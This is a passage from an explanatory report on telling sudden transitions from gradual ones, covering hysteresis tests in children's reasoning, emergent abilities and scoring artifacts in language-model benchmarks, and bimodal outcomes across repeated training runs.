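A hysteresis test can use a driver other than age. An experimenter can order similar questions so that the misleading feature gets gradually stronger and then weaker, and look for the points at which a child changes answers. In one version, van der Maas and Molenaar rolled a ball of clay into sausages 10, 20, 40 and 80 centimetres long, then back through 40, 20 and 10. At each step, the child had to say whether the sausage weighed the same as an identical ball.

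Of 65 children, 43 answered correctly every time. One child first thought the ball was heavier, changed to thinking the sausage was heavier when the sausage reached 40 centimetres, and changed back only when it had shrunk to 10. This is hysteresis, but when the child repeated the test, the two switching points had changed places. Van der Maas and Molenaar found 11 patterns with a jump or hysteresis and called the results inconclusive.

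Jansen and van der Maas (2001) ran larger tests with pictures of a balance scale in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*. Young children typically predict which side will fall by counting the weights, which psychologists call Rule I. Under Rule II, they also consider the distance from the centre when both sides have the same number of weights. Distance items show equal numbers of weights at different distances, so children using Rule I wrongly predict that the scale will balance, while those using Rule II answer correctly.

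The first experiment tested 314 children aged 6 to 10. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, describe it in detail. The children answered nine distance items in a row. The difference in distance rose from one step to five and then fell back to one, which made distance more noticeable and then less so. There were three patterns of interest:

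| Pattern | What the child did | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | Switched to right answers, then back to wrong ones at a smaller difference | 7 |
| Sudden jump | Switched to right answers and kept giving them | 26 |
| Maxwell | Switched in both directions at the same difference | 11 |

In a control test, the distance difference stayed constant while the weights changed color from black to white and back. No child showed hysteresis, but nine showed a sudden jump. Some of the jumps in the main test may therefore have come from answering a series of similar questions.

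Jansen and van der Maas also found two peaks and a partly empty middle. On a separate set of six distance items, the scores were mostly near 0 or 6. They tested for divergence by comparing items with one weight on each side to items with five. They expected clearer peaks when the weights were more noticeable, but the distributions were similar, so they did not find divergence. The test was a static version of a dynamical sign, because they didn't follow any child along two different paths. After a second experiment with 302 children, they concluded that four of the five signs strongly supported a discontinuous transition.

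The hysteresis result is weaker than it sounds, because random answers can produce the pattern even when no answer depends on earlier ones. Suppose that a child's chance of being right is 5, 20, 50, 80 and 95 per cent as the difference goes from one step to five. This child has an 18 per cent chance of showing the pattern, so about 40 such children in the sample would be enough to produce all seven cases. The control test would not catch this error, because it assumes a constant 50 per cent chance of success, which would produce only about 0.5 patterns on average among the same 40 children.

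A better check is to count loops in the reverse direction, where a child switches back to incorrect answers at a larger difference than the one at which correct answers began. Independent answers produce loops in both directions equally often, whereas true hysteresis produces more in the expected direction. Random answers are a poor explanation for the 26 sudden jumps, though, because the child in the example has only about a 0.3 per cent chance of showing one. Those children probably learned something or began to pay attention to distance during the test.

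### The same signs from gradual learning

Schapiro and McClelland tested whether gradual learning could produce the same signs. They trained a small neural network on balance-scale problems and gave it the children's test after each pass through the training data. The network had no explicit rules, and its connections changed a little at a time. If the output for one side was between one third and two thirds, they counted the answer as "balance". This alone produced two peaks and a partly empty middle, but not sudden jumps or hysteresis.

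They then added random noise during the test and let the network adjust its attention to weight and distance after each answer. The adjustment favoured whatever made the answer more definite. Hysteresis appeared in 2.0 per cent of 1,680 test sessions, compared with 2.2 per cent of the children, and a sudden jump in 5.2 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent of the children. The extended network therefore reproduced all four signs, although its long-term learning was gradual.

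The network matches the children less well on large changes. Each child took a six-item test before the hysteresis items and a similar one afterwards. Only five of the six items counted towards the score, which should be 1 under Rule I and 4 under Rule II. The score rose from 1 to 4 for about 6.7 per cent of the children, but in only 0.4 per cent of the network's sessions. Schapiro and McClelland accept that a few children may have switched rules abruptly. The adjustment of attention is also a positive feedback, so the network could have short-lived alternative states within a test. But hysteresis over a few minutes would not show that a child's long-term development jumps from one stage to another.

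### Strategies, items and hidden classes

A change of strategy can produce two peaks even if children move gradually from one strategy to the other. Suppose a child chooses either the old or the new method at the start of each test, and the chance of choosing the new one rises slowly from 0 to 100 per cent over a year. Each score is then either low or high, so the histogram has two peaks throughout the change even though there is no tipping point. Robert Siegler's "overlapping waves" theory describes a gradual shift of this kind, though children may also change methods within a test.

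The choice of items can also create peaks. Suppose ability is evenly spread from 0 to 1, and a child solves an item only if the child's ability exceeds the item's difficulty. If all ten items have a difficulty of 0.5, half of the children score 0 and half score 10. If the difficulties are evenly spread, so are the scores. Van der Maas and Molenaar reply that other tests made of equally difficult items usually have one peak. This is reasonable where luck and carelessness blur the threshold, but it doesn't help when nearly identical items all depend on noticing the same thing, such as distance.

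Hosenfeld, van der Maas and van den Boom (1997), in *Detecting bimodality in the analogical reasoning performance of elementary school children*, applied mixture models to six earlier sets of analogy scores. Each model treated the children as one, two or three groups, with a constant chance of success within each group. The two-group model fitted better than the one-group model in all six data sets, but it fitted well in only three. The three-group model fitted best in two of the others, and no model fitted the last one well. Hosenfeld and colleagues suggest that differences in age may have contributed to the poor fits, since the largest sample combined children from grades 2, 4 and 6.

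In one comparison, children who explained their reasoning aloud did better than a matched control group. According to a two-group model, thinking aloud raised the share of children in the successful group from 46 to 79 per cent, while the chance of success within each group barely changed. We would expect this if thinking aloud moved children from one way of reasoning to another instead of helping everyone a little. However, the samples had only about 60 children each, and the fitted curves did not have two visible peaks.

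Total scores also don't show which problems a child solved. Two children can each solve two of four problems without solving any of the same ones. Bouwmeester and Sijtsma (2007), in *Latent Class Modeling of Phases in the Development of Transitive Reasoning*, therefore recommend *latent class* models, which group children into hidden classes by their whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Each class has its own chance of success on each item, so the items can differ in difficulty. In data from 615 children, they found three classes that made sense as phases of development. But they stress that a single round of testing can't show whether children move between phases suddenly or gradually.

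Schapiro and McClelland object that latent class analysis assumes separate classes from the start, and that its results can depend on the restrictions the analyst imposes. A fairer test fits a gradual model to the same answers. Hofman, Visser and colleagues (2015) did this in *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited*. In their gradual model, each child gives some weight to the number of blocks and some to their distance from the fulcrum. They compared it with a model of distinct rules and with a hybrid, in which children belong to classes but their answers also depend on how unbalanced the scale is.

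A model with distinct rules fit best for 779 children who took a paper test, while the hybrid model fit best for 808 children who played an online game. The game had a time limit and rewards, and it showed the children after each answer whether they were right. The online group also had a smaller share of older children. The evidence for distinct rules therefore depends partly on who takes the test and how, even when the basic task is the same.

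## Benchmark scores compared across different AI models

While the psychologists tested the same children repeatedly, AI researchers usually compare different models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual definition of emergent abilities. On tests of such an ability, models do no better than guessing up to a certain scale and much better beyond it.

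On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On another test, about the meaning of words in context, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing. OpenAI suggested that the model's architecture or training method might be the cause. But Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later did better than guessing without the architectural changes OpenAI had proposed.

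Wei and colleagues described sudden jumps in AI abilities as phase transitions. But their graphs can't show two stable states or hysteresis, because each point is a separate model, and a steep but continuous curve would look the same.

They also anticipated the main objection, that strict scoring can hide gradual improvement. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests for language models, they measured the loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct answer. The loss fell even among small models whose scores were still close to chance.

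### How exact scoring hides gradual progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this objection into a general explanation. A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. Suppose that an answer has L tokens and that the model has the same independent chance p of getting each one right. Under exact-match scoring, which gives no credit unless the whole answer is right, its expected accuracy is p multiplied by itself L times:

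accuracy = p^L

For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

As a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 0.70 to 0.95, its exact-match accuracy rises from 3 to 60 per cent, while the number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a 0.50 chance per token solves about one problem in a thousand, so it would score zero on a 100-problem test about 90 per cent of the time.

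Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept exact scoring but added more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. This is good evidence that the original graphs exaggerated the jump, but they tested only four model sizes, too few to rule out a smaller jump between them.

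The formula also depends on errors being spread across answers. If a model got 70 per cent of sums entirely right and every token of the others wrong, its exact-match accuracy would be 70 per cent, not the 3 per cent the formula predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that tokens are not independent, but found that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under just two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave a point when the model's most probable option was correct. This alone proves little, because those two rules may have been the most common. In a more convincing test, researchers rescored the same outputs from the LaMDA models using the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a two-way choice, the Brier score is the squared difference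 between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

Even so, the multiple-choice rule produces a sharp jump only if many questions cross the threshold together. Suppose each question has two options, and the average probability a model gives the correct one rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.02 across questions, the score jumps from 50 to 99 per cent. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the score rises only to 60 per cent. A jump on a multiple-choice test may therefore mean that the questions were about equally hard for the models, as with the children's tests in which every item depended on noticing the same thing.

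A smooth measure doesn't solve the forecasting problem by itself. Wei and colleagues point out that the falling loss did not show at what scale accuracy would rise sharply. Anyone who needs correct sums also cares about exact matches, even if the number of wrong digits falls smoothly.

### Irregular scaling under better metrics

More recent work mostly accepts that scoring explains some jumps, but not all. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, plotting performance against each model's loss on ordinary text. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 per cent). The other 28 include tasks on which performance got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend, so they are not all evidence of sudden gains in ability.

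Some of this irregularity came from how the experiments were set up. One test of common sense had an irregular curve in one study and a smooth curve in another, although both studies trained models on the same text. Another test appeared to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that extrapolation remains difficult even with such metrics.

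Smooth loss is also weaker evidence against jumps than it seems. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes the hypothesis that a model learns each skill abruptly and that thousands of these small jumps add up to a smooth curve. The collapses of the hundred forest sites, two at a time, added up to a smooth curve in the same way.

One reply to the metric objection is to look for a break in several continuous measures at once. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in measures such as word length and vocabulary. A scoring threshold can't easily explain that, but results from a small model are weak evidence about which of the published jumps in large models were real. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a similar standard: a claim of emergence is stronger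 if it holds up under changes to the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions, and under a check of the mechanism inside the model.

Part of the dispute is about the word "emergent". Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that the debate over metrics misses the point, because these abilities belong to the network as a whole and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose calling behaviour emergent only if the system's parts together carry information about the outcome that they don't carry separately. An ability could meet either description even if it developed gradually.

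### One peak in ability, two peaks in the scores

Scoring can distort a histogram as well as a curve. Suppose that the abilities of many models follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of t, and that a benchmark converts ability into a score as follows:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−ability))

The average model scores 50 per cent. Near that score, one extra unit of ability adds about 25 percentage points, but near 2 per cent it adds only about 2. Converting ability to scores therefore spreads models out in the middle of the scale and squeezes them together at the ends.

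To find the peaks, write a for ability and s for the score. The density of scores is the density of abilities divided by the slope of the conversion, which is s(1 − s):

p(s) ∝ exp(−a²/(2t²)) / (s(1 − s))

Peaks and troughs occur where the logarithm of this density is level, which requires

a/t² = 2s − 1

The left side is a straight line in a, with slope 1/t². The right side is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, with a slope of 1/2 at a = 0. The two always meet at a = 0. If 1/t² is less than 1/2, the curve is steeper than the line there but flattens later, so they meet again on each side. The scores therefore have two peaks whenever t² is greater than 2.

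| Standard deviation of ability, t | Peaks in the scores | Models scoring below 20% | Models scoring 40–60% | Models scoring above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 8% | 31% | 8% |
| 2 | 2% and 98% | 24% | 16% | 24% |
| 3 | Almost 0% and almost 100% | 32% | 11% | 32% |

At t = 2, the trough in the score distribution is about half as high as the peaks. Yet the distribution of ability has a single peak, and there is no sudden jump. If a developer steadily improved one of these models, its score would rise smoothly through the whole range.

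The number of peaks also depends on the benchmark's difficulty. If the same models, with t = 2, took a test two units harder, their scores would have a single peak near zero. There are two peaks only if a model of average ability scores between about 26 and 74 per cent.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a curve of this kind to real data, with a separate slope for each benchmark. For these curves, the condition for two peaks is that the slope multiplied by the standard deviation of ability is greater than √2, or about 1.41. They list estimated capabilities for 17 well-known models, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 on their scale. If a larger group had normally distributed abilities with the same spread, a benchmark centred on it would need a slope above about 3.8. At that slope, a rise in score from 10 to 90 per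 cent takes about 1.2 units of capability, or two years of progress at the rate they estimate for leading models. Many benchmarks go from hard to nearly solved faster than this, so benchmarks steep enough to create two peaks are probably not unusual.

No published study appears to have tested whether the distribution of scores across many AI models has two peaks. The closest is *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance with questions based on 118 rules. It examines how each of 30 models' accuracy varies from rule to rule, so its histograms count rules instead of models.

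*DiagnosticIQ* calls these distributions strongly bimodal, but its own figures suggest otherwise. On average, 19 per cent of rules had accuracies of at most 10 or at least 90 per cent, while 31 per cent fell between 40 and 60 per cent, a range of the same total width. The study also uses Sarle's bimodality coefficient, (skewness² + 1)/kurtosis, for which values above 0.555 are conventionally taken to suggest bimodality. The average was 0.439. Of the two models said to exceed the threshold, one had a coefficient of 0.547, which is below it, and the other had 0.586. Even 0.586 isn't strong evidence of two peaks, because a lopsided distribution with one peak can also have a high coefficient. An exponential distribution has one of about 0.556.

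### Are AI models like patches of forest?

Even if someone found two peaks across models, and the S-shaped scale had not produced them, inferring two stable states would also require the five premises of the forest argument to hold for AI models.

The premise of shared conditions fails most clearly. Forest studies at least compared places with similar rainfall, while the models in a typical comparison differ in size, training data, method and release date. If half came out before an important new training method and half after it, that alone could easily give the scores two peaks. Sorting the models into groups would help, as it did with sites in the Amazon, but there are too few models. Ho and colleagues looked for families of models that shared a training recipe and had enough data on only three, with four models each. Repeated training runs that differ only in their random seeds come much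 closer to having shared conditions.

Models are also not a random sample, so a histogram of their scores may not include everything that training can produce. Slightly more than half of the models used by Ho and colleagues met at least one criterion for being notable, such as having over a million monthly users or setting a record on a benchmark. After excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, the group still had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The scores are unlikely to be missing at random, since few people give a weak model a very hard test or a strong model a very easy one. These gaps would thin out both ends of a histogram and could hide two real peaks. A developer may also abandon a failed training run without publishing anything about it.

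Benchmarks themselves create problems, much as the satellite product may have done for tree cover. Epoch AI, which developed the scale with Google DeepMind, explains that bad and extremely bad models both score zero on a benchmark, while very good and extremely good models both score 100 per cent. The floor is higher on multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, and errors in a benchmark can keep the highest achievable score below 100 per cent.

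The number of peaks can depend on how abruptly the scale reaches these limits. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent, and it fitted their data about as well as the S-curve. Suppose the models with t = 2 take a test that follows such a line, with each unit of ability worth 25 points. About 16 per cent of them score exactly 0, another 16 per cent score exactly 100, and the rest form a hump around 50. The histogram now has three peaks, though the abilities have not changed.

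People also choose benchmarks to distinguish between current models. Epoch AI's collection, for example, gives priority to benchmarks that models are not yet close to solving. A benchmark separates models best when its difficulty is close to their average ability and its scores rise steeply with ability. Under these same conditions, a single-peaked distribution of ability produces a two-peaked distribution of scores.

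Choosing individual questions has a similar effect. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI for language teaching, has a hard version made up of the 267 tasks, out of 1,000, on which the top three models all scored below 80 per cent. Switching to it lowered the same models' scores by about 12 to 15 percentage points without changing the ranking.

Selecting questions that a particular model got wrong can make models of equal ability score differently. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance on each of 1,000 questions, and the makers of a benchmark keep only the 500 or so that it failed. It scores zero on those questions, while an equally good model whose errors are unrelated to the first model's would score about 50 per cent. This kind of selection could have affected results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. Its creators chose questions that GPT-3 models tended to fail, and Wei and colleagues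 report that no GPT-3 model did better than chance. They list truthful answering as an emergent ability because the largest model in Google DeepMind's Gopher family scored more than 20 percentage points above chance. Smaller Gopher models also failed to beat chance, so selection against GPT-3 can't be the whole explanation, but it makes a comparison between the two families misleading.

The assumption that each system has had time to settle barely makes sense for a released model. Its weights are fixed because the developer stopped training it, possibly while it was still improving. A cluster of scores may therefore reflect common training budgets or developers' decisions about when a model is good enough to release.

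The noise premise is also doubtful, because the same gain in ability changes a score more in the middle of the S-shaped scale than near its ends. An extra half unit of ability raises a score of 50 per cent to 62 per cent, but a score of 2 per cent only to about 3 per cent.

### Putting models and tasks on one scale

*Item response theory*, which comes from human testing, tries to separate the ability of the person taking a test from the difficulty of the questions. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

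P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the ability of the person or model, D is the difficulty of the question, and α is the slope, which determines how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer estimates all three sets of values together by finding those that best match the observed answers.

Suppose one model scores 95 per cent on an easy test and 10 per cent on a hard one, while another scores 99 and 37 per cent. The gap between them is 4 points on the easy test and 27 on the hard one. But if every question has a slope of 1 and the questions within each test are equally difficult, both gaps correspond to the same difference in ability, about 1.65 units. Applying the formula in reverse to the earlier example would turn the two peaks at 2 and 98 per cent back into a single peak in ability.

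Ho and colleagues used the same equation but treated each benchmark as one large question, because results for individual questions were often unavailable. They had to fix a zero point and a unit for the scale, since only differences between C and D matter and changing the slopes can offset any stretching of the scale. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Models that share no benchmark can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

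This reduces floor and ceiling effects as long as each model has taken some tests of suitable difficulty. It can't give a usable estimate for a model that failed every question, because the formula would put its ability at minus infinity. The newest benchmarks pose a similar problem because few models do well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates these benchmarks' difficulty.

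Another approach is to choose questions to suit each model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) compares this with using 100 random questions per benchmark. For K2-65B, a measure of how much scores fluctuated was 14.7 with random questions and ordinary scoring. Switching to item response scoring raised it to 27.0, but also choosing the questions lowered it to 7.1. For the other five models, item response scoring alone usually helped, but choosing the questions as well always helped more. The choice of questions may therefore matter more than the statistical model.

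Giving each model a single ability score is also a simplification. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than Ho and colleagues' scale predicted, and worse on one involving images. Even so, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the scale explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation in scores.

The assumption of a smooth curve matters most for detecting jumps. If models acquired a skill abruptly once their general ability passed a threshold, the fitted curve would have a very steep slope, and the jump would be attributed to the benchmark. With a slope of 50, for example, a score rises from 10 to 90 per cent over 0.09 units of capability, which leading models gain in about two months. Only a few models are released in that time, too few to distinguish this curve from a true discontinuity.

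The choice of curve also determines how abilities are spaced, and changing the spacing can add or remove peaks, as an arcsine transformation can. So a single peak in estimated ability doesn't prove that the two peaks in the original scores were artificial. A range with no models in it is stronger evidence of separate groups, because stretching the scale differently can make the range very narrow but can't fill it.

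## Repeated training runs of the same model

Researchers can avoid most of the differences between released models by training one design many times and changing only the random seed. The runs share an architecture, a source of training data and a training length, so they match the ecologist's "same conditions" much more closely than patches of land with the same rainfall do. They are also independent, as the dip test requires.

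Repeated training runs resemble one of the experimental designs in Schröder and colleagues' review, in which identically treated copies end up in different states by chance. But the review accepted such results only if the states lasted, which a score at the end of training can't show.

Training runs with the same seed can still end differently. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a network of about 12,000 weights on sums in which only the last digit counts, running each of 300 seeds three times, on 1, 4 and 16 processor threads. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. The results on 4 and 16 threads were identical, but between one thread and four, 49 of the 300 seeds changed from success to failure or the reverse. The total number of successes hardly changed, from 74 on one thread to 81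 on four, which suggests that the design of networks like this one determines how often they succeed but not whether a particular run will.

### Counting and adding with hundreds of seeds

Zhao and colleagues used 200 seeds at each model size in their addition experiment, which supplied one of this report's two opening histograms. They first published it as *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), and the February 2026 version has more runs and an extra task. In a second experiment, with 250 seeds at each size, the models had to count from one number to another, in sequences of up to 30 numbers in training and up to 60 in the test.

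Zhao and colleagues varied the depth and width of the networks separately. Depth is the number of layers, which process the text one after another. Width here means the number of attention heads (the parts that learn attention patterns) in each layer.

In both tasks, the runs split into two clusters at many sizes, so a curve drawn from one run per size could look smooth or sudden by chance. Zhao and colleagues used two measures from earlier work to find the smoothest and most sudden curves among the counting runs. Both divide the overall change in score by a typical step from one size to the next. "Linearity" uses the root mean square step, and "breakthroughness" uses the root median square step, which a single large jump barely affects.

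For example, scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.89 and 0.90 have a breakthroughness of 90 and a linearity of about 2. Five evenly spaced scores from 0 to 0.90 have a value of 4 on both measures. Seed 93 gave the most sudden counting curve and seed 205 the most linear one, although both runs used the same training method.

Zhao and colleagues point out that runs with the same seed at different model sizes are not meaningfully connected, because a larger network has a different set of starting weights. Each curve is therefore a series of separate random draws. The two extreme curves show results that chance can produce, but not how often such results occur.

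*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a smaller example. With one seed, performance seemed to level off as the amount of supervision rose, then jumped to 32.8 per cent. When the researchers added two more seeds at each setting, the average rose steadily instead.

### A gradual change in the success rate

A simple mixture shows how a jump can come from a gradual change. Suppose that every failed run scores 0, every successful run scores 0.9, and larger models succeed more often:

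| Success rate | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 and 0.9 equally |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.9 |

As the success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the mean score doubles from 0.27 to 0.54, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 0.9. A developer who trains one model at each of these two sizes has a 42 per cent chance of seeing the score jump from 0 to 0.9, a 46 per cent chance of seeing no change, and a 12 per cent chance of seeing a drop from 0.9 to 0.

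A researcher needs about 42 training runs at each size to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Most studies that repeat their training use three to ten runs.

The addition results broadly follow this pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the mean rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy was above 20 per cent. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually, except between two and three layers.

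The counting task shows why it helps to separate the success rate from the accuracy of successful runs. As the networks became wider, mean accuracy fell over part of the range and then recovered. The fall came from a lower success rate, since the average accuracy of successful runs (those above 50 per cent) kept rising. For example, if failed runs score zero and the success rate drops from 0.8 to 0.5 while the accuracy of successful runs rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the mean falls from 0.56 to 0.45. Someone who saw only the mean would conclude that larger models were worse at the task, even though they did better whenever they learned it.

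### Where the second peak appears

The smallest addition models all failed on the longer sums. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, and their scores formed a separate high cluster from the start instead of gradually splitting off from the low one. Most runs at these sizes still failed, and the most common score became high only in larger models.

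Zhao and colleagues measured this change with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far the runs in one histogram would have to move to match another. The distance to the histogram of the largest models fell sharply when the second peak appeared, then changed more gradually. They interpret the threshold as the minimum capacity needed for the task. In the counting experiment, single-layer networks were nearly perfect on sequences of the lengths used in training, but all of them, whatever their width, failed on longer ones.

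In a summary for lay readers, Zhao and colleagues write that the switch "isn't really sudden at all". That is a fair description of the success rate above the threshold, but not of the threshold itself. A forecaster with one run per size would probably miss the threshold, because at the smallest size where a run can succeed, it is more likely to fail than succeed.

The threshold may be less abrupt than it looks. Depth comes in whole layers, and going from one attention head to two doubles the width, which roughly quadruples the number of weights in each layer. A steep but continuous rise could occur between the two sizes. Rare successes are also easy to miss. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

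In the cubic equation, an upper stable state appears when the parameter *a* rises above −0.385, while the lower one remains. The addition histograms look similar. But if small networks can't represent the solution, and larger ones can but don't always find it in the time available, the histograms will look the same whether or not failure is a stable state.

### Partly retrained language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times is expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained the whole network further on mixtures of news articles and practice questions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. They used 20 reinitialisations for each mixture in the first version of the paper and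 80 in the 2026 version.

When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored near zero. At 10 per cent the runs split into two clusters, and above 20 per cent they all beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Every run of the model with 1.5 billion weights beat guessing at 10 per cent, so there was no low cluster. Zhao and colleagues conclude that larger models acquire the ability more reliably from the same data.

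Their comparison of sizes is flawed because they trained the smaller model for two epochs and the larger one for five. They chose these lengths so that performance on a validation set would level off, but some of the smaller model's failed runs might still have succeeded with three more epochs. The larger model's accuracy can also have two peaks, as an appendix reports for a set with 20 runs for each of several mixtures.

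The two clusters are also weak evidence of differences in knowledge. A model that doesn't answer with a valid option scores zero. Runs in the low cluster had failed to learn the answer format, and some in the high cluster did no better than guessing. The original 0.5-billion-weight model scored 39.5 per cent before the researchers replaced its last layers, so most of the relevant knowledge was probably already in the network, and the runs differed in whether they relearned how to express it.

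### Two peaks under a continuous measure

Exact-match scoring could have created the gap, as it may have created some of the jumps between models of different sizes. To check this in the counting and addition tasks, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct token in an answer, averaged over the test. This measure changes smoothly as a model improves, but the runs still formed two clusters at many model sizes.

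On MMLU, the high cluster was visible in both accuracy and loss. The failed runs all had accuracy near zero, but their losses fell into separate groups. The dip test on a continuous loss rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). Training loss, however, had only one peak, so the split affected a particular ability more than the models' general progress.

A continuous measure can still create peaks by stretching the scale. Suppose that a is the log odds of a correct answer, and that across seeds it follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t. The probability of a correct answer is then s = 1/(1 + exp(−a)), and the loss is −ln s. Applying the method used earlier for benchmark scores, the peaks and troughs in the loss occur where

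(a − m)/t² = s

The right side of the equation never rises faster than 1/4 per unit of a, so there can be more than one solution only if t is greater than 2. For the probability itself, t must be greater than about 1.41. At t = 2, the odds of a correct answer are about 55 times as high for a run one standard deviation above the average as for a run one standard deviation below it. Chance could produce a spread this wide between runs of the same model, but it would be a striking result even without two peaks.

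Discrete outcomes are therefore the best explanation for the two clusters. The evidence from the addition experiment is stronger than the tree-cover histogram because the runs share the same conditions. It still doesn't show whether the failed runs could have stayed in the lower cluster.

### Stuck or merely late

A run in the low cluster is stuck if more training under the same conditions would leave it there, and late if it would eventually succeed with more training. Stuck and late runs can have the same final score.

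Scores from repeated training runs can form two separate peaks just because some runs learn a task later than others. Suppose every run eventually learns the task, after 150,000 steps on average with a standard deviation of 27,000, and each takes 2,000 steps to go from a low score to a high one. If the researcher stops all the runs at 150,000 steps, about half will have a low score, about half a high one, and only about 3 per cent will be in between. By 195,000 steps, about 95 per cent will have learned the task.

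These figures are close to those in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), a study of *grokking*, in which a network does well on new examples only long after it has learned its training examples. For a setting near the boundary between success and failure, the standard deviation across five seeds was 18 per cent of the average time. The study notes that whether such a network succeeded within the limit of 150,000 steps could depend on chance.

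Zhao and colleagues also trained for a fixed 10,000 or 30,000 steps, depending on the task. Their learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, followed a cosine schedule. If such a schedule ends at zero, the rate is only 2.4 per cent of its peak when a tenth of training remains. The weights of a run still in the low cluster at that point could hardly change, so the run would look stuck even if the low cluster were not a stable state.

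*Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) measured success by the share of variation that a network's predictions explained. Two of six runs of a standard transformer (the usual architecture for language models) broke through at around 4,000 and 6,000 steps and reached about 98 per cent. Three stayed at or below 1.2 per cent for all 50,000 steps. The sixth had reached 31.5 per cent and was still rising when training stopped. A histogram of final scores would show this run as a third kind of outcome, though it was probably just late. The three flat runs could also have been late, or they might never have broken through.

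Low training loss doesn't prove that a failed run is stuck. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, two of 24 runs failed despite low training loss and confident answers. They had settled on a solution that fitted the training data but didn't combine skills in new ways. Such a run may well stay there, because training has little left to correct. But networks that later grok also have low training loss while they are failing, so the two runs might have succeeded with more training.

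Feedback during training would be better evidence of a trap. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), a program learned by trial and error, and its runs split into those that "escaped" and those that "stalled". In stalled runs, at least 85 per cent of the equations solved during training came from the easiest class, while the runs that escaped solved a more even mixture. A program that solves mostly easy equations gets mostly easy successes to learn from, which could keep it solving mostly easy ones. The study found no sign that the stalled networks had lost capacity, or that too many easy equations in the training set caused the stalling. It didn't test directly whether the feedback was strong enough to keep a run stalled.

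### Runs that keep moving

Final scores are also hard to interpret if a run hasn't settled on one rule. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each mixture of training sentences. Moving the first auxiliary verb and moving the main one gave the same answer in the training examples but different answers in the test sentences. In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary, "does", to the front, while the simpler rule moves the first one, "doesn't".

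Every run scored perfectly on sentences like those in training. On the test sentences, runs with stable scores ended at either 0 or 100 per cent, depending on which rule the model had learned. In other runs, scores rose and fell throughout the 300,000 training steps. Qin and colleagues found two clear peaks only after excluding these unstable runs.

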